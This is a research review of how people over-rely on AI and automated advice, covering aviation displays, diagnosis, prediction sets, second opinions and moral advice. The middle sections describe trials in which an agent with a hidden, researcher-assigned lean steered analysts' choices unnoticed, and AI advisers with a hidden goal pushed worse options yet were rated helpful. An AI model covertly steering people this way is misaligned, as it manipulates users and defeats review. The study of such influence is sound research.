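Each pilot faced two unusual situations with each display. In one, the software couldn't find a shorter route, with two turns, through a gap between two patches of bad weather. In the other, new bad weather appeared on the map, but the software didn't account for it.

| Display | Flew through the gap | Took the shorter way around new weather | Best decisions |
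|---|---|---|---|
| Plain map | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 14 of 16 |
| One suggested route | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 16 |
| Safe area and distances | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 16 |

In Friesen and colleagues' experiment, pilots did just as well with the plain map as with the constraint display, so removing the suggestion may explain the constraint display's whole gain. Without the plain map for comparison, the constraints would have seemed very successful. They may still have had a small benefit that the experiment couldn't detect, because it had only eight pilots and they made all but two decisions correctly with the plain map.

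When the new weather appeared, the suggested route ran straight through it, and the pilots knew the suggestion was wrong. Half of them still went around the weather on the side the suggestion favoured, although the other side was shorter. Friesen and colleagues suspect that seeing the route had primed them. An experimenter who recorded only whether pilots accepted the suggestion would count these pilots as having rejected it and miss its influence on their decision.

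The pilots still preferred the advisory display, and rated it highly even for the situations with new weather. Some found the constraint display hard to learn and said that using it properly took a lot of work. The suggested route also had an advantage on the course without hidden weather, where the software had data on all the weather. Pilots never overestimated how much of the flight their fuel would cover when they had the suggested route, but did so four times with the plain map and five times with the constraint display.

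### How colours and sorting bring back a default

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) gave 32 airline pilots a table of airports to use when diverting a simulated flight. Each pilot used one of four versions. The plain version listed facts about each airport. A second ranked the airports and recommended up to three. A third made no recommendation but highlighted possible problems in yellow and red, starting before any emergency. The last used highlights during normal flight and added the ranked recommendations once something went wrong.

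In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport, and the software's first recommendation was nearby Hanover, which did not account for the many other flights that would also divert there. Zhang and colleagues counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering this traffic.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
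| Ranked list | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Highlights | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Highlights, then ranked list | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Only the difference between the ranked list and the plain table was statistically significant. Seeing other recommended airports evidently did little to make pilots question the first one. The two pilots with the ranked list who thought of the traffic had both ignored the recommendations and started from their own options.

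The highlights created a weaker default. The software marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and many pilots found the mark hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe. One said he had looked at Hanover partly because red "doesn't look so good". Pilots who were given the plain table had the same runway report, but they dismissed it with a brief comment or didn't mention it.

Sorting can also create a default. The versions without recommendations listed the nearest airport first. When a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, many pilots considered only the first airport in the table, and 31 of the 32 diverted to Casablanca, the nearest. That was a reasonable choice in such an urgent case, and pilots with the plain table made it too. Fourteen pilots said they would normally prefer Faro in Portugal, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. Sorting by flying time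 ranks airports on speed alone, which is more appropriate when a passenger has a heart attack than when an airport has closed.

The software ranked airports by a weighted sum, and pilots could edit its criteria. Some who disagreed with the ranking relaxed criteria until their preferred airport ranked first, then took the new ranking as confirmation. One pilot couldn't get the result he wanted and reconsidered his choice. An adjustable display can therefore show what a recommendation depends on, but it also lets people change the ranking to support a decision they have already made.

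### Ranked lists of diagnoses

Doctors often list alternative diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, tested whether a list from a language model has the same benefit. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without the model. The others saw either a single diagnosis from GPT-4, its five most likely diagnoses in order with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

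The list raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points over the group without AI, and the single diagnosis raised it by 5 points. Neither gain was statistically significant. The diagnosis with reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points, which was statistically significant.

| What radiologists saw | Gave the model's diagnosis when it was right | Gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
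| One diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

For the list, these figures count only the top diagnosis. The ranges reflect whether the model's explanation was right. Radiologists who saw five diagnoses chose the top one nearly as often when it was wrong as when it was right. This fits the rival expectation and is the opposite of what a list of alternatives is supposed to achieve.

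Asking GPT-4 for a different format also changed its answers, which seriously weakens the comparison. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases when it gave a list, five when it gave a single diagnosis and four when it gave its reasoning. The errors in the lists may also have been more convincing, and radiologists might have made some of them without GPT-4.

Spitzer and colleagues also analyzed only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, the list group scored 96%, the reasoning group 94%, the single-diagnosis group 90% and radiologists without AI 78%. Since the scores were so high, the model was probably right in most of these cases. The results suggest that a list does no harm when its first entry is right, but they are little help in judging what happens when the first entry is wrong.

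Of the seven cases with a wrong first diagnosis, three had the right one further down the list and four didn't list it at all. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses create an illusion of completeness, so radiologists don't consider a sixth. That could explain mistakes in the four cases where the right diagnosis was missing, but not in the three where it was listed.

Showing several options is more useful when the task is to produce a list. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that 20 clinicians working on 302 difficult published cases compiled more comprehensive lists of possible diagnoses with a language model and ordinary reference sources than with the reference sources alone. A fuller list makes doctors more likely to consider the right diagnosis, but they still have to decide which one to treat.

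Even when people see two options instead of one, the benefit can be limited to cases where the AI is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment that included 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, which a system would normally refer to a person. The AI was right on 46 of them. Seeing its two likeliest answers made people much more accurate on those 46 but gave no meaningful gain on the other 76. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its answers adopted a wrong one more than half the time.

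### Sets that contain the right answer at a stated rate

The length of a list can convey uncertainty. A prediction set is a list built to contain the right answer at a stated rate, such as 90% of the time, and it gets longer when the AI is less sure. The usual method is conformal prediction.

The designer begins with *n* past cases whose right answers are known. For each case, the designer subtracts the probability that the AI gave to the right answer from 1, so that a high score means the AI did badly. The designer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes as a threshold, *q*, the score at position

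$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where α is the acceptable miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past cases and a miss rate of 10%, *q* is the 90th score. In a new case, the set includes every option whose probability is above 1 − *q*.

If *q* is 0.8, for example, the set includes every option the AI gives a probability above 20%. An AI that gives three diagnoses 90%, 6% and 4% would display only the first, while one that gives four diagnoses 45%, 35%, 15% and 5% would display the first two.

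The guarantee holds only on average, and only if new cases resemble the old ones. If four-fifths of cases are easy, sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time overall could contain it in 98% of easy cases but only 58% of hard ones. A reviewer who relied on the 90% figure in a hard case would then be far too confident that the set contained the right answer.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared such sets with lists that always showed the AI's three most likely answers. In the main experiment, 450 people recognised briefly flashed objects, labelled the emotion in online comments or classified names in sentences. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and neither showed the AI's ranking or probabilities.

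People were more accurate with the variable sets than with the fixed lists on all three tasks, scoring 59% versus 55% on the emotion task. The advantage was largest when the set contained only one option, which amounts to a single recommendation. With a method that produced longer sets, accuracy on the emotion task fell to 57%. The results therefore favour showing one answer when the AI's confidence is high and several when it is low, rather than always showing several.

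People also chose from the sets about as often as the stated rate implied. On the emotion task, the researchers told them that the set contained the right answer 92% of the time, and they picked an answer from it 92% of the time. That doesn't show that they rejected the set when it was wrong. Someone could match that rate by ignoring the set in a random 8% of cases, but they would ignore a wrong set in fewer than 1 of every 100 cases. On two of the three tasks, the AI's top answer alone was more accurate than people who saw the sets.

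*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a person has no well-defined best way to use such a set. Probabilities of 45% and 35% would produce the same two-item set as 70% and 21%, although a doctor might treat the two patients differently. The doctor has to estimate the missing probabilities from experience.

The method can't give a similar guarantee for value tradeoffs, because the designer needs past cases with known right answers to set the threshold. Nobody can say how often lists like the frail patient's three treatments contain the right choice, even though they may look just like prediction sets.

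### A second opinion that may disagree

In principle, disagreement between two advisers should be a good warning sign. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this by asking people whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, using the reviewers' own star ratings as the correct answers. Everyone saw the judgment of an AI that was right on 15 of the 20, and some also saw another person's judgment.

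In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. The estimates imply that, for a typical person and film review, a disagreeing second opinion lowered the chance of following wrong advice from 79% to between 49% and 59%, and the chance of following right advice from 87% to between 67% and 73%. The drop was larger for wrong advice, but the AI gave right advice three times as often, so people had more chances to reject right advice.

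Frequent disagreement also means that at least one adviser is often wrong. The second advisers who disagreed most with the AI matched it on only about 6 of the 20 film reviews. They could have been right on at most about 11, which assumes that the AI was right on all six and that they were right on all five reviews the AI got wrong. A reviewer who treats every disagreement with a fairly accurate AI as an AI error will often side with the worse adviser.

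One result from this experiment did fit the idea that alternatives make people more vigilant. Even when the second opinion agreed with the AI, people were less likely to follow the AI's wrong advice but not significantly less likely to follow its correct advice. This pattern did not recur in a second experiment with 516 people, in which agreeing opinions also made people less likely to follow correct advice.

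In that second experiment, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI. The stated source did not significantly affect reliance, and in two of the four versions with second opinions, participants were significantly less accurate than with the AI alone. But all the second opinions actually came from people. Two real AI models may make the same mistakes, as the near-unanimous answers about alternatives to chemotherapy illustrate. A reviewer would then see the models agree and get no warning of the mistake.

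Letting people decide when to ask for a second opinion had more promising results. In a third experiment, with 336 people, this option still reduced overreliance and increased underreliance overall. But among people who asked at least once, second opinions that usually agreed with the AI reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance. People who ask may be more careful to begin with, although Lu and colleagues compared them with similar people who couldn't ask.

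A single AI that draws on several kinds of data can also produce conflicting advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that showed people the separate components of such advice, which sometimes contradicted each other. The displays changed how often people followed the AI but not how well they told right advice from wrong. When people overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

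When an AI is strong, a second opinion from it may help mainly because its answer is better than the person's. In the diagnostic trial described in *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% with an AI as a second opinion and 85% with it as a first opinion. The AI alone scored 87%, so the trial provides no evidence that combining the two opinions was better than using the AI's alone.

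### Arguments and comments instead of answers

An AI can also supply arguments and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which an AI either listed the evidence for and against each possible answer or challenged the user's preferred answer. Users classified texts, a factual task. Both approaches had advantages and disadvantages compared with a direct recommendation.

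Reicherts and colleagues tested a more personal version, in which the AI comments on the user's reasoning. Twenty-one people, most of them with investment experience, managed a simulated portfolio of funds. In one stage, an assistant recommended funds to buy or sell. In another, participants wrote down their plan and reasons, and another assistant inserted comments about matters such as risk and diversification. About half of the participants used each assistant first.

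| Average or share | AI recommends | AI comments on the user's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds examined, out of 31 | 13 | 20 |
| Time from the AI's input to the first trade | 2.1 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Felt confident in their decisions | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the results | 43% | 67% |

People examined more funds when they had to write a plan, and they were less confident afterwards. This may not mean they were more vigilant, because most of the extra time went into writing the plan, before they received the AI's comments. Once they had the comments, they started trading slightly sooner than people did after a recommendation. The study had no group that wrote plans without receiving comments, so it can't show whether the comments contributed anything.

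The assistants also influenced the trades to different degrees. With the recommending assistant, 45% of the trades matched its suggestions, though people might have made some of those trades anyway. With the commenting assistant, 23% of the trades departed from the original plan. Portfolios became slightly more diversified across countries with the comments and across sectors with the recommendations. Reicherts and colleagues ran no significance tests, and 21 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

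Choosing investments is closer to a value judgment than labelling film reviews is, because the best portfolio depends on how much risk the investor will accept. But the researchers told everyone to invest for a cautious 40-year-old, so participants didn't decide on the tradeoff themselves. The researchers also instructed the commenting assistant not to recommend particular funds, but it occasionally did so in early tests.

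## Reviewing advice on value judgments that have no checkable answer

An experimenter can score a diagnosis against a biopsy, but no test can score the choice between chemotherapy and comfort-focused care, even when the forecasts are clear. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that the standard approach to overreliance assumes a correct answer exists.

### Measuring influence with a coin flip

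Counting how often people agree with the AI isn't enough to measure rubber-stamping. If an AI advises 100 analysts to judge farms by their yield per hectare and 85 do so, all 85 might have chosen that measure without the advice.

The solution is to randomise which option the AI favours. If a coin flip decides, the analysts who hear the case for option A are on average the same kind of people as those who hear the case for option B. Any systematic difference between their choices must then come from the advice:

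$$\text{influence} = P(\text{choose A} \mid \text{AI favours A}) - P(\text{choose A} \mid \text{AI favours B})$$

An influence of 0 means that the advice made no difference overall, and 1 means that everyone did what the coin dictated. If the AI favours each option half the time, the share of choices that agree with it is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1 + \text{influence}}{2}$$

so an AI that everyone ignores still gets 50% agreement.

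High influence is not necessarily harmful, since an analyst who finds two options equally good loses nothing by following the coin. The measure also can't distinguish people who found the AI's argument convincing from people who went along to save effort.

### Fifty analysts and an agent with a hidden lean

Herdağdelen and colleagues used this method in a trial published in October 2026. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), a summary by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives the reason for it. People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions, including those that depend on their experience and values.

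The participants were 50 analysts trained to estimate programmes' effects from data. Each spent about an hour working on a report for a fictional farming cooperative with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. The cooperative subsidised a voluntary advisory service and had to decide whether to extend it to all farms or end it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%.

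Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the five decisions that each analyst had to make. Both options were defensible every time.

| Decision | Options | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | Whether the cooperative cares more about output or about thrift |
| Comparison | Compare farms after adjusting for their differences, or compare how they changed over time | Which assumption about the farms is more believable |
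| Coverage | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | Whose gain the cooperative wants to know |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or each by its production | Whether large farms should count for more |
| Recommendation | Extend the service, or end it | Whether the estimated gain is large enough |

The weighting decision shows how such a choice can reverse a recommendation. Imagine a cooperative with one large farm that grows 90% of the crop and nine small ones that grow the rest. The service raises productivity by 1% on the large farm and by 6% on each small one. With the same data and equally good statistics, the average gain is 5.5% if every farm counts equally, which is well above the board's threshold, but 1.5% if farms are weighted by production, which is well below it.

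The trial concerns judgment calls in general, only some of which involve value tradeoffs. The choice of outcome and the weighting come closest to value judgments, whereas the comparison method depends on factual assumptions that the data may not settle.

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would lean towards. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, the agent's hidden instructions required it to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and switch options if the data clearly favoured the other one.

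### How much the coin decided

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. They chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (p < 0.001). If the agent never pushed anyone towards the opposite option, its randomly assigned lean determined about 72% of these choices. Participants would have made the other 28% the same way regardless, and half of those matched the agent's lean by chance.

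IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the influence. With only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed moderate differences between such groups, but it doesn't support the idea that experience protects against the influence.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a much weaker effect of 17 percentage points, equivalent to agreeing with the agent 58% or 59% of the time, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). One likely reason is that participants already had their own estimate and could compare it with the board's threshold, so this decision was closer to having a checkable answer. Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent's lean led people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. The estimated effect was 23 points, also not significant (p = 0.110).

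However, the earlier coin flips had already shaped many of the final recommendations. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on the four analytical decisions predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The 82% is less secure than the main result because four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, which leaves about three people per combination. Still, a manager who questioned only the final recommendation would probably find that it followed from the estimate, and would have no reason to ask how the analyst had arrived at it.

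Analysts who had already taken a side when the agent contradicted them switched sides 60% of the time. That was 53 points more often than analysts whose agent agreed with them (p < 0.001), which implies that about 7% of the latter also switched. The agent's influence across all decisions was larger, at 72 points. Committing to a view may have made analysts slightly less easily influenced, or those who committed early may have known more to begin with. The 60% figure is probably based on a few dozen decisions at most, because the agent stated its preference first in 77% of cases.

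### What the agent left out

The agent didn't deceive anyone. The paper, as quoted by KIberblick, attributes the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and participants often didn't ask. In 39% of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. That looks very much like rubber-stamping, although we can't tell from a transcript what someone considered silently.

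KIberblick compares the effect to anchoring, the tendency of the first number or proposal in a discussion to pull later judgments towards it. In its account, the anchor was especially strong here because many analysts probably had no opinion yet and the agent gave arguments along with its proposal.

A more charitable reading is that analysts with no preference took the agent's suggestion as a reasonable way to break a tie. The participants knew the methods but not farming, and both options were defensible, so these analysts had little reason to spend part of the hour debating. This could explain much of the 86%, but it fits less well with the analysts who had taken a side and then gave it up.

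### Why people's own accounts are poor evidence

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. According to KIberblick, nobody suspected that the agent's position had been set in advance, and people who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

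The 15% is weaker evidence of unnoticed influence than it appears. An analyst asked why she chose yield per hectare is expected to give a reason, and "the agent suggested it" isn't much of one. She may also repeat the agent's argument because she thinks it is right. But the coin flips imply that many of these analysts would have defended the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way, so a good written justification is poor evidence that the analyst weighed both options.

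This is a problem for organisations that keep written reasons as proof of human review. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully capture its influence. It would be harder to produce records of what a reviewer looked at, and for how long, by repeating what the AI said. Colorado's hiring rules call for this kind of evidence.

Asking people whether advice was helpful is also a poor way to detect bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people make financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. Some consulted one of two versions of an AI with a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. These versions multiplied the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight.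 In the financial scenarios, 87% and 79% of participants still called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser.

Unlike the analyst trial, that experiment had a right answer in each scenario, because the researchers had designed one of the four options to be the best. One type of inferior option was a product that didn't exist, and a buyer who chose it would soon discover the mistake. The cooperative would never make a similar discovery about weighting farms equally, because neither of its choices was a mistake.

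### Better analyses, with the judgment calls made elsewhere

Analysts worked faster and more soundly with the agent. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, against 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The coin flips determined which side the agent took, not who had an agent, so this comparison is more open to bias than the one between sides. Still, the gap is large enough that telling analysts to work without AI would probably do more harm than good.

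The two results also make the influence harder to notice. A supervisor who checks an AI-assisted report for mistakes will find fewer than before, and may conclude that the human analyst is doing the job well. As KIberblick observes, a review that looks only for errors won't catch the agent's influence on judgment calls, because the choices it favoured aren't errors.

The trial was limited to a single task with synthetic data. Nearly a third of the participants had at most two years of professional experience in analysis, and all of them were working in an unfamiliar field. A farm economist might have had firm views about yield per hectare and resisted the advice. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had started.

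The researchers had also instructed the agent to take sides. In a separate check, an agent without such instructions picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so ordinary agents have preferences too. But they might argue less insistently or mention the alternatives more often, so the 86% may not apply to everyday use.

The consistency of uninstructed agents raises a different concern. In the trial, the coin flips at least spread the agent's influence evenly between the options. If many teams use a model that always leans the same way, they may reach the same answer and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such a false consensus, including in AI safety reviews, where several teams may rely on the same model.

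Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest several remedies. Agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Tools could flag judgment calls as they arise, and analysts could state their assumptions. Organisations could identify the decisions that need independent judgment and set aside time for them. The trial tested none of these remedies, because every participant worked with an agent that argued for one side.

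Its data offer slight evidence on asking for the user's view first. The influence was still 53 points among people who had already taken a side, so recording an opinion may help somewhat but is unlikely to be enough. Presenting both cases at least supplies what the agent left out. But an agent can argue one case better than the other, and a reader who sees two good arguments still doesn't know how much the recommendation depends on the weight given to each value.

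### Moral advice with and without reasons

The analyst trial can't show whether the agent's arguments persuaded people or whether people would have followed a bare recommendation. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, separated the two possibilities by removing the argument. They asked a question purely about values, which was whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge into the path of a runaway trolley if that is the only way to stop it from killing five people.

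Before answering, the 1,269 participants read a short piece of advice for or against pushing. Half the versions included an argument. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor", although ChatGPT wrote all of it.

| Advice | Said pushing was right when advised to push | Said pushing was right when advised not to | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
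| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The argument made no significant difference with either source. Most of these percentages are based on about 170 people each, so the experiment could have missed a difference of several points. But the figures are close in all four relevant comparisons, with no sign that arguments had a large benefit. Arguments did make the advice seem more plausible. Among people who followed ChatGPT, the average plausibility rating was 4.31 out of 6 with an argument and 3.49 without one.

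Krügel and colleagues conclude that people find dilemmas unpleasant to decide and that any advice offers an easy way out. They also noticed that people who followed ChatGPT's advice rated their advisor's moral authority lower than people who followed the moral advisor did, but rated the same advice as more plausible. Perhaps the ChatGPT group followed the advice first and justified it afterwards. However, the ratings came only from people who had followed the advice, so the same pattern would appear if those who doubted ChatGPT's authority followed its advice only when they found it convincing.

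The measured influence of the advice may be somewhat too high because Krügel and colleagues excluded anyone who later misidentified the advice or its source, which probably removed some people who had paid it little attention. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show which of the two recommendations moved people more. The stakes were imaginary, and a doctor who has to explain a decision to the patient's family may be less willing to accept advice without thinking it through.

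ChatGPT has also changed since December 2022, when it produced the answers that Krügel and colleagues used. They note that later versions identify the trolley dilemma and don't take a side. This protects people only when the model identifies a question as moral. A tool that ranks treatments by a weighted score gives no sign that the question is a moral one, since its recommendation looks like the result of a calculation.

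### Deferring to advice or responding to its reasons

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) examined the distinction more closely in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. People defer when they adopt a view because of who holds it, and they respond to reasons when they examine the argument and judge it sound for themselves. Deferring to a physicist about phases of matter is sensible, but many philosophers find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend or a priest says so, partly because the believer then gains no understanding of why it would be wrong.

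Three studies used everyday conflicts between self-interest and altruism, such as whether to take the last slice of pizza. In the first, people read advice written by a language model and attributed either to an AI or to a human philosopher. They rated the human adviser as more trustworthy but found both equally persuasive. In the second, people first interacted with a real model set up to give either sensible advice or inappropriate and tangential advice. The quality of this earlier advice did not affect how persuasive they found the model's later moral advice.

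In the third study, the model gave good reasons for its recommendation, no reasons or obviously absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, but absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues infer that people judge each response separately and accept it if it seems good enough.

This minimal scrutiny can lead to rejection, so it isn't quite rubber-stamping, but it would catch only obviously bad advice. The analysts' agent never gave such advice, because both of its possible positions were defensible. A system that weighs survival against comfort in a slightly unusual way would also pass this scrutiny.

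The evidence for deference is less clear than the paper's title suggests. If people were deferring in the usual sense, they should have listened more to the adviser they trusted more, but they didn't. The finding about reasons also has another explanation. In everyday dilemmas, people can supply the reasons themselves, so a bare recommendation may simply direct their attention to reasons they already know. Someone who reads "offer it to your partner" doesn't need to be told why that would be kind, and the argument for pushing the stranger, that it would save five lives and end one, is already in the question.

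If this explanation is right, reasons could matter more in specialised decisions. Few doctors need reminding that comfort matters, but a doctor might not know that a particular ranking would reverse if comfort counted slightly more. Unlike the arguments in these moral experiments, that fact can't be guessed from the recommendation.

### From doubt about facts to doubt about values

The analyst trial and the moral-advice experiments measured how people respond to a recommendation and the argument for it. None showed participants that the AI was unsure how to weigh the objectives, so they provide no direct evidence on whether such a display reduces rubber-stamping. The experiments on confidence figures showed participants the AI's uncertainty about facts. How far their results apply to value tradeoffs depends on why each effect occurred.

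Effects that come from attention probably carry over to value judgments. Pilots looked at fewer alternatives when they were shown a high chance of a safe landing, and they found it hard to ignore a red mark on a runway they considered safe. Neither reaction depends on whether the question has a correct answer. A label such as "robust to most weightings" could reassure a reviewer in the same way, even if the designer had chosen a narrow range of weights.

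A good confidence figure is less likely to help reviewers with value judgments, because its benefits depend on the figure being higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Uncertainty about values can't distinguish them this way, but it can still be relevant to a case, depending on whether the people affected have different priorities.

The rule for when to check a recommendation needs a similar change because it relies on the probability that the recommendation is right. For a value tradeoff, the closest substitute is the probability that the person whose values count would choose the same option. Reviewers can then check by asking that person or consulting a policy that specifies how much weight each value gets.

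For the frail patient, whose weight on survival lies somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8, asking about priorities would improve the decision only slightly on average. Full chemotherapy scores higher than comfort-focused care for 76% of those weights, so a doctor who accepts it without asking will go against the patient's priorities 24% of the time. In those cases, comfort-focused care is better by at most 0.05 points on the tool's scale of 0 to 1. Averaged over the whole range of weights, the loss from not asking is about 0.006 points.

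If the doctor knows nothing about the patient and the weight could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the tool would recommend comfort-focused care. Accepting that recommendation without asking the patient loses about 0.064 points on average, more than ten times as much, because some patients would have gained a lot from chemotherapy by their own standards. The share of weights that favour an option is therefore a poor guide to whether the doctor should ask. Face matches are different, because a wrong match does the same damage whether the software was nearly certain or almost evenly split.

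Reviewers may also have more to contribute to value judgments than to factual ones. In the trivia tournaments, which had factual answers, players improved on the AI mainly by using their own knowledge. A doctor who has talked to the patient, or a manager who knows what the cooperative's members complain about, has information that a model may lack. The analysts had no such information because the cooperative was fictional. This makes the trial a hard test, and reviewers who know the people affected might follow the AI less.

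Having one's own values is evidently not enough to resist advice, however. Participants in Krügel and colleagues' study needed no special knowledge to judge whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge, but the advice still shifted their answers by 43 to 59 points.

An experiment on displaying the AI's uncertainty about values could use the coin-flip method and show the display to only some reviewers. It would need a second measure, because a display that just made reviewers contrary would also reduce the AI's influence. The experiment could, for example, ask reviewers for their own view beforehand and record how often their final choice matches it. The first row below comes from the analyst trial and assumes that the agent agreed and disagreed equally often. The other two rows are invented.

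| Reviewers who already have a view | Keep it when the AI agrees | Keep it when the AI disagrees | Influence | Final choices that match their view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts in the trial | 93% | 40% | 53 points | about 67% |
| Reviewers who reject 30% of all advice at random | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 50% |
| Reviewers who resist when they disagree | 93% | 70% | 23 points | about 82% |

The second group follows the AI less than the analysts did, but its members' choices match their own initial views no more often than chance. Matching an initial view is an imperfect standard, because a good argument should sometimes change a reviewer's mind, but it would at least separate reviewers who apply their own priorities from those who have only become suspicious of the AI.

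Unlike the pilots with the icing aid, reviewers would also find it hard to learn from experience whether such a display was any good. A patient who regrets chemotherapy gives the doctor some information, but the regret may come from bad luck or a poor forecast, and nobody learns how that patient would have felt about the alternative. A display that regularly left out an important objective could stay in use for years without anyone recording an error.

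## How workload, repetition and the order of judgment change the effect

Most participants in the experiments described so far reviewed a few dozen cases or fewer. A reviewer at work may see hundreds of recommendations a week for years, with other tasks waiting. A display that helps in the laboratory can lose its effect at work if it takes too long to read, appears too often or is too much trouble to act on. Almost all the evidence on these problems comes from studies of factual questions.

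### More issues than people can track

If a reviewer handles 200 recommendations a day and spends 30 seconds reading the uncertainty display on each, the displays add 100 minutes of work. Unless the employer allows time for this, the reviewer has to skip displays or hurry through other work.

Working memory is also limited. In *From Overload to Convergence*, Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026) studied this limit with 32 people who negotiated as tenants against GPT-4 as the landlord. Each negotiation covered one, three, five or seven issues, such as which utilities the rent included, with seven options per issue. Three issues allowed 343 possible agreements, and seven allowed 823,543.

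Each side had a private table showing how many points each option was worth, so people had to work out from the landlord's offers what it would accept. On utilities, if the rent included everything, the tenant got 110 points and the landlord 20, or 130 in total. The midpoint of the scale gave a total of 120, and an option near the tenant's end gave 135, so splitting the difference wasted points.

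Tenants won about the same share of the points available to them with three issues as with one. That share dropped sharply at five issues and again at seven. The experiment didn't include four issues, so it is unknown whether the drop starts at four or five.

The same people then negotiated with a visual aid that shaded the options the landlord seemed likely to accept and that were worth enough to the tenant. A bar showed how close the two sides were to agreement. With the aid, tenants' results no longer fell significantly as issues were added, and they reported less mental effort. When there were seven issues, their agreements were 12.4 points closer to the Pareto set with the aid than without it. When there was only one issue, the aid made almost no difference.

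Everyone negotiated without the aid first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai report in one place that the aid shortened the conversations and in another that it lengthened them, so it is unclear whether the aid would save a busy reviewer time.

The aid displayed uncertainty about what the landlord would accept, which is a question of fact. The tenants' own priorities were fixed, with every issue counting equally. A reviewer who must also decide how much each objective matters has a harder task. The number of pairs that can conflict rises from three with three objectives to 21 with seven, so a display that listed every conflict would soon exceed what the tenants could manage unaided.

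### Warnings that stop registering

Hospitals have long dealt with warnings that appear too often. Prescribing software alerts doctors to allergies, drug interactions and unusual doses, and doctors can usually override the alerts. Many alerts about medicines that can disturb the heart's rhythm are based on theoretical or very low-quality data, according to Schneider, Punjani and colleagues (2026) in *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*.

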